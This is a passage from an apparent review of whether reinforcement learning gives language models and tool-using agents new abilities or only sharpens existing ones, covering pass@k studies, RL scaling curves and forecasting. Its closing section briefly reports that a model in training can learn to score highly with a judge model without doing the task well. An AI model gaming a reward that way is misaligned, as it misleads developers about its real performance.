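In the experiments discussed so far, the model writes one answer and a program marks it. An agent is a language model that repeatedly issues a command, such as a search query or a program to run, reads the result and decides what to do next. Two groups reported in 2026 that models trained with reinforcement learning on such tasks still outperform their starting models at large k, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found for single answers.

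The argument that tools change the answer starts from questions that need more than one search. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) give the example "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?" in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* The agent has to read about the film before it knows whose nationality to look up. An agent limited to one search can't do this, and they argue that no number of fresh one-search attempts makes up for the missing second search.

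That is a good reason to expect two searches to beat one, but the starting model can also search twice, so it doesn't show that training helps. A better reason to expect training to help is that agent tasks are long, so a modest improvement in each round can make the whole task feasible, as it did in the ten-step example.

### Counting attempts and searches together

Zhai and colleagues extend pass@k with a second budget, T, the number of searches the agent may make in each attempt. If c_T of n attempts succeed, then

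PASS@(k,T) = 1 − C(n − c_T, k) / C(n, k)

This is the usual estimate of pass@k, applied to an agent with up to T searches. At T = 0 it is ordinary pass@k.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had one tool, a keyword search that returns the best match among ten paragraphs. The questions came from HotPotQA, where each question needs facts from two of the ten paragraphs. The model can look up the two facts independently in comparison questions, but in two-step questions the second search depends on the result of the first. The test had 100 questions of each kind, plus 100 mathematics problems without the search tool.

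One copy of the model trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps on 200 HotPotQA questions, with up to five searches per attempt and a reward for an exactly matching answer. Another copy had supervised training on the same 200 questions. It imitated example search sessions that the researchers had built from HotPotQA's notes on where the evidence is. Neither copy trained on mathematics. Each model then made 64 attempts at every test problem, with up to five searches per attempt on the HotPotQA questions:

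| Test | Starting model solved | RL gained | RL lost | Supervised gained | Supervised lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Two-step questions | 77 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

On two-step questions, the model trained with reinforcement learning does slightly worse than the starting model when each gets one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%), but better when each gets 64 attempts (81% against 77%). Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with tools "genuinely enlarges the agent's capability boundary".

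### How much a gain of four questions proves

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. If the starting model and the trained model were equally good at 64 attempts, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur by chance about 22% of the time. The comparison between the two kinds of training is more convincing. Only the reinforcement learning model solved nine of the two-step questions, and only the supervised model solved one. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

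Even that comparison is weak evidence about supervised training in general, because the supervised model was trained to copy 200 sessions that followed a fixed template, while the reinforcement learning run generated 16,000 sessions of its own.

Pooling the two kinds of search question gives ten gains and two losses, a split that would happen by chance about 4% of the time. But comparison questions may not test ability well, because many have only two plausible answers. The supervised model solved 67 of the 100 within 64 attempts without searching.

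After imitating 200 search sessions, the supervised model solved five more mathematics problems and still solved every one it had solved before. This was a larger net gain than reinforcement learning brought on two-step questions. The search sessions are very unlikely to have taught the model mathematics, so luck or side effects of the training can evidently shift a score by this much.

The two-step result also varied between versions of the trained model. A checkpoint from 150 training steps earlier solved 78 of the questions instead of 81. Another run added a small bonus for retrieving new combinations of paragraphs. It stopped early because of a memory problem, and its model gained four questions and lost three.

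If reinforcement learning had taught the model to chain searches, its lead should appear only when it may search at least twice. The scores on two-step questions, with 64 attempts each, don't follow that pattern:

| Searches allowed | Starting model | Reinforcement learning | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 9% | 20% |
| 1 | 67% | 71% | 54% |
| 2 | 76% | 80% | 72% |
| 3 | 76% | 78% | 75% |
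| 5 | 77% | 81% | 73% |

The lead over the starting model is four points with either one search or five. The starting model solves 67 of these questions with a single search, although the argument from interaction implies that one search isn't enough. There are only ten paragraphs to choose from, so a query made of words from the question may find the second paragraph directly, and 64 attempts give the model many chances to guess the rest.

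Allowing more searches can even lower the score. On comparison questions, the starting model's single-attempt score fell from 31.6% with two searches to 18.6% with five. Zhai and colleagues prove that the score can't fall as T rises, but their proof assumes that the agent behaves the same way and leaves the extra searches unused. In practice, an agent that is free to keep searching may do so when it should answer.

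It is also odd that training lowered the score on one attempt, since the reward depends only on whether single attempts succeed. This may be because the model's behaviour became more varied. In 64 attempts at a two-step question, the trained model tried an average of 45.5 different sequences of searches, compared with 40.1 for the starting model. A higher sampling temperature can have a similar effect, as it did with Codex. Zhai and colleagues sampled every model at 0.7 and list a test of other temperatures among their most urgent next steps. Without that test, we can't rule out that the starting model could match the trained one if sampled at a higher temperature.

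### Unlimited attempts in the definition, 64 in the test

Zhai and colleagues define an agent's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once given unlimited attempts. By that definition, training can hardly expand the boundary, because the starting model would also solve practically every problem with unlimited attempts.

Their test instead measures which problems a model solves within 64 attempts. A starting model that fails all 64 attempts at a problem may still have a success rate of up to about 4.6% on it, at 95% confidence. On two-step questions, the starting model's score rose from 67.5% with 16 attempts to 77% with 64, or nearly five points per doubling. Another doubling might well have taken it to the 81% that the trained model reached with 64.

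The researchers explain the gain by saying that training reweights strategies the starting model already had, "without meaningfully enlarging the underlying strategy set". They examined the five two-step questions that only the trained model solved. In all five, the starting model found the right first paragraph but then repeated its first question, searched too narrowly or picked out the wrong name. The trained model made nearly the same first search and copied the right name into its second search. Training sharpened the individual steps, which counts as expansion only because the whole question became solvable within 64 attempts.

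The mathematics of the ideal update also carries over to agents. The probability of a whole session is

product over all rounds of π(command | history) × E(result | history, command)

where π is the model's probability for a command and E is the environment's probability of returning a given result. Training changes π but not E, so E cancels when we compare the trained model's probability for a session with the starting model's. The ideal update then raises the weight of every successful session by the same factor, e^β, and can't create a session that the starting model would never produce.

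Tools change how probable successful sessions are before reinforcement learning starts. A model might guess an obscure name once in a million attempts, but after a search returns the name, the model can copy it almost every time.

### Why game-playing programs kept improving

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, and DQN learned Atari games from scratch. Yue and colleagues argue that a language model can't learn from scratch this way because the space of possible answers is too large to search without pretraining.

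They call pretraining a "double-edged sword" because it also keeps the model close to what it already writes. Attempts that differ from this usually earn no reward, and the training update then makes them even rarer.

Another advantage of self-play is that even a player that moves at random gets wins to learn from, because practically every game of Go has a winner. A language model has no guarantee of ever succeeding at its task.

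Yue and colleagues suggest that agents could escape this limit, because results from an environment give the model experience that pretraining didn't contain. An environment with ten paragraphs and one search tool provides very little of that experience, so the suggestion needs testing in richer environments.

### Agents that learn to recover from mistakes

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to write programs with test feedback, call software tools, query databases and cross a grid called FrozenLake. The trained models stayed ahead of their starting models as the number of attempts rose to 128. The same happened with two other training algorithms and on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. This repeated result is much harder to attribute to luck than a gain of four questions.

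The lead depends on how many rounds the agent gets. The table shows the share of tasks that Qwen3-8B solves at least once in eight attempts, before and after GRPO:

| Task | Maximum rounds | Before, a quarter of the rounds | After, a quarter of the rounds | Before, all rounds | After, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 70 | 34.0% | 31.9% | 58.5% | 78.0% |
| Programming | 10 | 42.8% | 31.5% | 56.8% | 66.5% |
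| Tool calls | 24 | 4.8% | 3.8% | 37.8% | 45.0% |
| Database queries | 10 | 29.8% | 27.0% | 40.8% | 49.4% |

When limited to a quarter of the rounds, the trained model does worse on all four tasks. The programming result is the most informative because the agent submits a complete program in every round and could in principle succeed in the first.

To find out what had improved, Zhu and colleagues put the 4B model and its trained version in identical situations and compared their next actions. The trained model acted better in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of those on the grid. When they introduced a mistake just beforehand, it did so in 67.3% and 65.7%. In the tool tasks, the trained model corrected a failed call in its next action 41.4% of the time, up from 27.2% before training.

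Recovering from mistakes more often can matter a great deal in long tasks. Suppose an agent goes wrong in 20% of its rounds and gets one chance to fix each mistake. At the two recovery rates from the tool tasks, it would finish a 20-round task 4.3% of the time before training and 8.3% after. It would finish a 60-round task about 0.008% of the time before training and 0.057% after. With 128 attempts at the 60-round task, the starting model would have a 1% chance of finishing at least once and the trained model 7%.

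The losses under tight limits seem to come from how the agents were trained, not from reinforcement learning itself. When Zhu and colleagues varied the number of rounds during training, the 8B model beat its starting model on all four tasks when limited to a quarter of the rounds. With the full number of rounds, it did at least as well as the model trained the ordinary way.

Zhu and colleagues also found that, on Terminal-Bench, the trained model's individual commands are nearly as predictable to the starting model as its own. But whole successful sessions by the trained model are about e^228 times more probable under the trained model than under the starting model. They take this as a sign that training teaches the agent to combine familiar actions into long sequences.

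That fits the recovery results, but the first measurement covers only the commands, while the second also includes the reasoning the model writes before each one. Small differences in style also add up, since a log-probability difference of 0.01 per token comes to 200 over 20,000 tokens. And the chance of solving a task depends on the total probability of all successful sessions, which can be substantial even when each session is extremely unlikely.

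Databricks, a data and software company, claims in *KARL* (2026) that reinforcement learning took its document-search agent "beyond sharpening". The company trained the agent on two kinds of search task and reports that it also improved on four others. This is evidence that the training transfers, but a higher average score could still come from solving familiar kinds of problem more reliably.

Zhu and colleagues' curves are better evidence of expansion, but 128 attempts is not many. In the dice puzzles that Wu and colleagues tested, the starting model trailed far behind at 128 attempts and had caught up by 8,192. The amount of work in an agent's attempt also varies. A programming agent that keeps revising may submit ten programs where another stops after three, so a comparison at equal numbers of submissions would show how much of the lead comes from persistence. Zhu and colleagues also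 report average scores, not which tasks each model solved, so their results don't show how many tasks the trained models could no longer solve.

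## Is reinforcement learning a separate way to scale language models?

Developers have long improved language models by pretraining them with more parameters, text and computation. Reinforcement learning would be a separate way to scale if a developer could keep the same base model, repeatedly multiply the computation used for reinforcement learning, and get a more capable model each time. Most comparisons so far compare a trained model with its starting model at one or two points in a run, which doesn't show how long the gains continue. Scaling curves do, but most of them plot single-attempt scores, which can keep rising while the set of problems the model can solve given many attempts stays the same size.

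### Three readings of the gains

The most optimistic view is that reinforcement learning is a separate way to scale language models. The model generates its own practice, so more computation gives it more practice, and AlphaGo Zero became very strong that way. If this view is right, scores should keep rising with more reinforcement learning on a fixed base model, both on single attempts and when the model gets many attempts at each problem (large k).

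Yue and colleagues' results suggest that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining. If so, gains should be large at first, as the model learns to do reliably what the base model does only once in a few hundred attempts. They should stop once it can do so, and further gains would require a better base model.

Pretraining and reinforcement learning may also improve each other. A base model that solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts needs about a billion attempts to write a million correct solutions. If reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 50%, it needs about two million. The developer can add those solutions to the next base model's training data. That model then starts with a higher success rate, so the next round of reinforcement learning gets rewards on problems that used to be too hard.

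Some evidence supports the second half of this loop. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) describes a study that continued pretraining on a small, high-quality set of reasoning data and reported large gains in mathematics after the later training stages, including RLVR. Another study added reasoning traces written by an algorithm and found improvements after reinforcement learning, though only on small datasets and narrow tasks. These studies show that better data before reinforcement learning helps, but not how much of the benefit remains when the data comes from an earlier model's reinforcement learning run.

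### What a better success rate is worth

Even if reinforcement learning only sharpens, the sharpening can be worth a great deal. Suppose a program checks answers and accepts every correct one, but also accepts 1% of the wrong ones:

| Success rate per attempt | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts until the first success | 1,000 | 50 | 2 |
| Attempts for a 99% chance of a success | 4,603 | 228 | 7 |
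| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 9% | 67% | 99% |

The last row, with one success in 1,000 attempts, matters most. Wrong answers are so common there that even this fairly good checker accepts about ten of them for every correct one, so the user can't trust an accepted answer even after running a thousand attempts.

When a model succeeds on half its attempts, the user may not need a checker and can instead take the most common answer. If the wrong answers all differ, only the correct answer can repeat, and it appears at least twice in ten attempts 99% of the time. This doesn't work when the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, because its most common mistakes will outnumber the correct answer.

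Sharpening is as useful as a new ability when the user can't recognise a successful attempt or can't risk failed attempts before it. A patient with a medical question can't check the answer against a key, and an agent that sends the wrong email can't take it back. The same is true when the task is one step in a longer job, because a step that fails 999 times in 1,000 will almost always make the whole job fail.

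Using reinforcement learning to raise a model's success rate is less valuable when checking is exact and attempts are cheap. A computer can verify a proof written in a formal language, and one valid proof is enough to settle an open conjecture. At a cent per attempt, a proof that turns up once in 1,000 attempts costs about $10. Training that raises the rate to one in two cuts the cost to two cents, which saves money on a proof the user could already afford. But if the proof turns up once in a billion attempts, it costs about $10 million, and training that raises the rate to one in 1,000 makes it affordable to people who could never have paid that much.

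### A curve with a ceiling

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) set out to predict the result of a large run from a smaller one, as developers already do for pretraining. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, and they fitted this curve to the results:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed on problems held out from the training set, C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning, and R₀ is the value of R before that training. A is the value R approaches as C grows. C_mid is the computation that gives half the possible gain, and B controls how quickly the curve rises. With B = 1, a run gets 91% of the possible gain at ten times C_mid and 99% at a hundred times.

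The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8B model and extended it to 100,000. The later scores closely followed the prediction. This is good evidence that gains from reinforcement learning are predictable enough to plan around, at least on problems like those in training. Runs with small batches kept improving on such problems while their scores on outside tests stalled.

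The researchers' best recipe has a fitted ceiling of 61%. They fitted a sigmoid curve, which always levels off, so the existence of a ceiling follows partly from the choice of formula. But changes to the recipe raised the ceiling. Computing the model's output scores (logits) with higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61% in one comparison, and longer answers raised it too. The 52% ceiling was therefore a limit of the training method, not of the base model.

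The base model also mattered, since Meta's larger Llama-4 Scout passed the 8B model's score with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation. A developer who keeps the same base model therefore gives up one of the most effective ways to get a higher score from the same amount of reinforcement learning. The comparison leaves out the extra computation used to pretrain Scout, so it can't show whether additional computation helps more in pretraining or in reinforcement learning.

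All these scores are averages over single attempts, so the curves show how reliability grows with compute, but not whether the model can solve problems it couldn't solve before.

### The price of a tenfold increase

Over the range that developers have reported, returns often look log-linear, so each tenfold increase in computation adds about the same number of points. Whether this is good depends on how much the next tenfold increase costs. Ord (2025) argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that it will soon cost too much.

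Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worked from charts that OpenAI published for o1 and o3. On AIME, he estimates, letting the model think for 100 times as many tokens raises the score from 20% to 80%. The same gain from reinforcement learning takes 10,000 times the training computation. He combined this with two outside estimates of how extra thinking compares with extra pretraining:

| Gain | Pretraining | Thinking per answer | Reinforcement learning |
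|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly o1 to o3 | – | 3 times | 10 times |
| AIME from 20% to 80% | – | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| One GPT generation, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 100 times | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

Scaling up reinforcement learning was still good value at first because developers started with so little of it. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total training cost by only 9%. Khatri and colleagues estimate that it cost 3.75% as much as pretraining for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so a tenfold increase would raise the total by about a third. When the two stages cost the same, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes training 5.5 times as expensive, and beyond that point the total cost grows almost in proportion to the amount of reinforcement learning.

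In July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that it had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training on Grok 4. Ord thought other leading laboratories were close behind. He expected a further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute to bring perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

Ord's estimates are rough. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of the o1 chart, so he had to infer the scale, and his rate for reinforcement learning comes from one kind of mathematics test. If o3 also started from a better base model than o1, reinforcement learning contributed less than he estimates and scales even worse. However, his million-fold figure assumes that the method stays the same, and a better method can substitute for more computation, as the precision fix did.

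Ord also thinks that most of the improvement from base models to the first reasoning models came from thinking longer, with answers about 30 times as long in his example. Reinforcement learning made the longer answers useful, but part of the apparent gain from training depends on the user paying for the extra length every time.

His exchange rate has a consequence that he doesn't draw. Suppose a tenfold increase in pretraining adds P points and a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds B points. With a fixed total budget, the best split is the one where moving a little computation from one stage to the other makes no difference. This happens when reinforcement learning gets a share of

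B / (P + B)

On Ord's figures, six tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute give about the same gain as two in pretraining compute. Each tenfold increase in pretraining is therefore worth three in reinforcement learning, and the best share of the budget for reinforcement learning is a quarter. A developer who keeps that split and multiplies the whole budget by ten gains a third more than from a tenfold increase in pretraining alone. Reinforcement learning would then be worth scaling alongside pretraining, but not instead of it.

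### Varying the two stages separately

Outside researchers can't test this on commercial models because they can't retrain them with half the pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess instead. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. They then ran GRPO on chess puzzles, rewarding the model only if every move was right. Because the models were small, the researchers could test many combinations of different amounts of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

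Their results fit a simple law:

score = f(pretraining loss) + g(model size, pretraining tokens) × log₁₀(C / C_ref)

Models with a lower pretraining loss, meaning they predicted the next token better, tended to score higher after reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more tokens also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning computation. The two stages therefore aren't independent, and a fixed exchange rate between them, like Ord's, is only an approximation.

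The best share of the total budget for reinforcement learning grew with the budget. For a 20-million-parameter model, it rose from 5% to 32%. The researchers used the fitted law to find the best recipe at each budget, which gave shares of about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. These are close to the quarter that follows from Ord's figures. The match is probably partly luck, since one estimate comes from tiny chess models and the other from charts about competition mathematics, but both suggest that reinforcement learning should get the smaller share.

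The results are less favourable to reinforcement learning when models get more than one attempt. Single-attempt scores rose throughout training, but the share of puzzles that the larger models solved within 16 attempts stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell a little. More pretraining often raised the 16-attempt score more than reinforcement learning with the same amount of computation. In this experiment, pretraining did more to increase the number of puzzles a model could solve at all, while reinforcement learning did more to help it solve them reliably.

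Shen and colleagues don't conclude that reinforcement learning only sharpens. On hard puzzles, they found that training sometimes lifted a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three. They describe such moves as nearly absent before training, but a model that plays a move 5% of the time has a 56% chance of playing it at least once in 16 attempts, so many of these moves may already have been easy to find by repeated sampling. On the same puzzles, training also often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred, which helps explain the flat scores.

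The researchers tested the law on mathematics with 14 checkpoints of a 1B model, pretrained on between 10 and 200 billion tokens. Again, checkpoints with more pretraining improved faster during reinforcement learning and scored higher after it. The researchers measured only single attempts in mathematics, so only the chess results support the finding about 16 attempts.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained 100-million-parameter models on artificial word problems to study what a base model has to know before reinforcement learning. They counted an answer as correct only if every reasoning step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. On problems of this length, reinforcement learning raised the share solved in one attempt but not the share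 solved within 128 attempts. On longer problems, the share solved within 128 attempts rose, most dependably when the model had practised on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which it could already solve occasionally.

The base model also needed some exposure to a subject before reinforcement learning could build on it. The researchers gave the problems a new setting, with different names and objects but the same arithmetic. Pretraining included this setting only in two-operation problems. When these made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill to the new setting. When they made up 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

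This small amount of data made such a difference that it is rather artificial to credit the result to one stage. Pretraining supplied a few very easy examples, and reinforcement learning built on them to produce long solutions. But the models are tiny and the problems are uniform, and nobody knows what the equivalent of 1% would be for a real subject such as law or biology.

### More computation spent on what?

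A scaling law treats computation as a single quantity, but a reinforcement learning run divides it among several tasks. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) kept total computation roughly fixed and varied the shares used to generate rollouts, update the model and run a second model that graded the reasoning. With simple rule-based rewards, the runs with the highest rewards used about 72% of the computation for updates. With a 7B grading model, they used about 44%.

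A larger model also gets fewer rollouts and updates for the same money, so two laboratories could report equal spending on reinforcement learning but have done quite different training. The effect on ordinary test scores was small here, though. Of 500 problems, the best run with the cheapest reward solved 70.8% and the best run with the grading model solved 71.4%, a difference of three problems.

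The training problems can matter more than the training budget. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base for 200 steps of GRPO, one on 48,000 mathematics problems and the other on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. With up to 1,024 attempts per problem on CodeContests, a set of programming competition problems, one version solved more problems than the base model and the other solved fewer.

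On most of the mathematics tests, the trained models did better than their base models with one attempt but worse with 1,024, as in the 2025 study. On Boxnet, the planning puzzle on which ProRL had gained most clearly, training the Qwen model only on mathematics raised its score from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34.0% to 51.0% with 1,024. The gain must therefore have come from skills that carried over, which also makes it harder to attribute the earlier Boxnet result to practice with the puzzle's answer format.

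Cheng and colleagues explain both outcomes with a theory in which the language model first picks a strategy, such as exhaustive search or algebra, and then carries it out. Training on some problems makes the strategies that worked there more likely to be used on similar problems too. In the idealised limit of their theory, only the most strongly supported strategies remain, in the same proportions as before. If none of them suits a new problem, the success rate falls to zero. If the right one remains and the others don't, the success rate can rise from nearly zero to nearly 100%, even though the model already had the strategy.

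They also compared the strategies each model used in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The trained model used fewer strategies per question (2.66 against 3.24), but 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy that none of the base model's 16 answers had used. The 12.7% is weaker evidence of new strategies than it looks, because a second batch of answers from the base model would also contain some strategies missing from its first.

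The budget for reinforcement learning isn't enough on its own to predict how much a model will improve. Cheng and colleagues derived log-linear and S-shaped curves from their theory, but how well a fitted curve predicted later training depended on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test.

### What frontier models show

The most capable models use far more computation than any of these experiments, and people often cite their progress as the main reason to believe that reinforcement learning is a separate way to scale language models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, judged in September 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less training computation than GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model. The best score on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen faster since 2024, when the first reasoning models came out.

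One would expect both facts if reinforcement learning had become a powerful way to scale, but neither isolates its effect. OpenAI hasn't published how it divided the computation for GPT-5, so Epoch had to estimate the split. More efficient pretraining can also let a model beat one trained with more computation. Meta says its Muse Spark recipe reaches the same capabilities as Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computation. An improvement of that size could by itself explain GPT-5's lead.

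The index doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either, because newer models also think longer before they answer, train on better data and often learn from text that other models wrote. The timing doesn't fit perfectly, since Epoch dates the change of pace to about April 2024, some months before OpenAI released o1.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) is more informative because it removes one of these explanations. The report describes a model with 35 billion active parameters out of about a trillion. Microsoft pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens, deliberately included no text generated by language models, and tried to filter out any that had slipped in. The model had seen no reasoning traces when reinforcement learning began. Its single-attempt scores on AIME 2025 and on hard programming problems then rose log-linearly over thousands of steps, and the finished model scores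 97.0% on AIME 2025.

A laboratory can get a strong reasoning model, and the gains of a long run, without distilling an existing model. The run did include self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, and Microsoft had already steered the last part of pretraining towards mathematics, science and code. The published curves show only single attempts.

No developer appears to have published a comparison between a frontier model and its own base model that gives each many attempts per problem. The closest evidence is a Meta chart showing that Muse Spark's scores on its training problems grew log-linearly with the amount of reinforcement learning, both with one attempt per problem and with 16. Meta presents this as a sign that the model became more reliable without getting worse in other ways. But 16 attempts are few, so the rise could come from sharpening alone, where training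 makes the model more likely to give correct answers that the base model could already produce. Scores on training problems are also weak evidence of how well the model would do on new ones.

### What follows for forecasts of transformative AI

A forecaster who treats reinforcement learning as a separate way to scale can expect progress to continue even if pretraining runs stop growing. Laboratories that still spend much less on reinforcement learning than on pretraining can scale it up cheaply, and better training recipes get more out of each GPU-hour.

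People who expect progress to slow accept much the same curves as those who don't. Microsoft presents log-linear gains as a success, while Ord calls similar returns "breathtakingly inefficient". The two descriptions are compatible, because a constant gain for every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute looks fast while each increase adds a few per cent to the total cost, and slow once it multiplies that cost by five or more. In Ord's example, getting one GPT generation's worth of improvement from Grok 4 through reinforcement learning alone would take five new data centres for each GPU in the existing one, and five years of the world's electricity. He concludes that poor scaling lengthens the time until very capable AI arrives.

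A year later there is no clear sign of the slowdown. Epoch's index was still rising in September 2026 at about the pace it has kept since 2024. Ord could fairly reply that he expected one more jump, and that developers can also raise scores with longer thinking, new base models and better methods. His argument is about how much reinforcement learning alone can improve models, which the index can't measure.

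If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities a model gained in pretraining, it can improve each base model only so far. A forecaster should then watch pretraining and expect progress to slow between new base models. Timelines could still be short, because much economically valuable work consists of long sequences of ordinary steps, and a model that can sometimes do each step may lack only reliability. If so, reinforcement learning could automate a lot of work without teaching the model anything new.

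Conversely, someone convinced that reinforcement learning finds new solutions could still expect slow progress, because each further gain takes ten times as much compute as the last. A forecast therefore needs separate estimates of what training adds and how much compute it takes.

If reinforcement learning on one model improves the next base model, forecasts based on one fixed base model are too pessimistic. Each generation would begin where the previous one's reinforcement learning left off, and improvements could compound, just as resetting the reference model lets the odds of a rare success multiply. The pace would depend on how long a full cycle takes and how much skill carries over from one model to the next. There are no public measurements of how much carries over.

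Reinforcement learning may run short of good tasks and reliable rewards before it runs short of computation. Khatri and colleagues scaled up their runs largely by reusing the same problems. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, argue that continued progress needs a growing supply of useful tasks and trustworthy rewards. Programs can check mathematics and code, but much valuable work has no exact answer. For that work, developers use other models as judges, and a model in training can learn to get high scores from the judge without doing the task well.

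Systems that invent their own tasks and check their own results could ease this shortage, and Yang and colleagues see them as a possible way past the limits of human supervision. They also warn that the model, the task generator and the judge may adapt to one another, so that the reward keeps rising while performance on independent tests does not improve. People who expect continued gains assume that developers can find enough good tasks to avoid this, but a scaling curve from mathematics doesn't show whether developers will.
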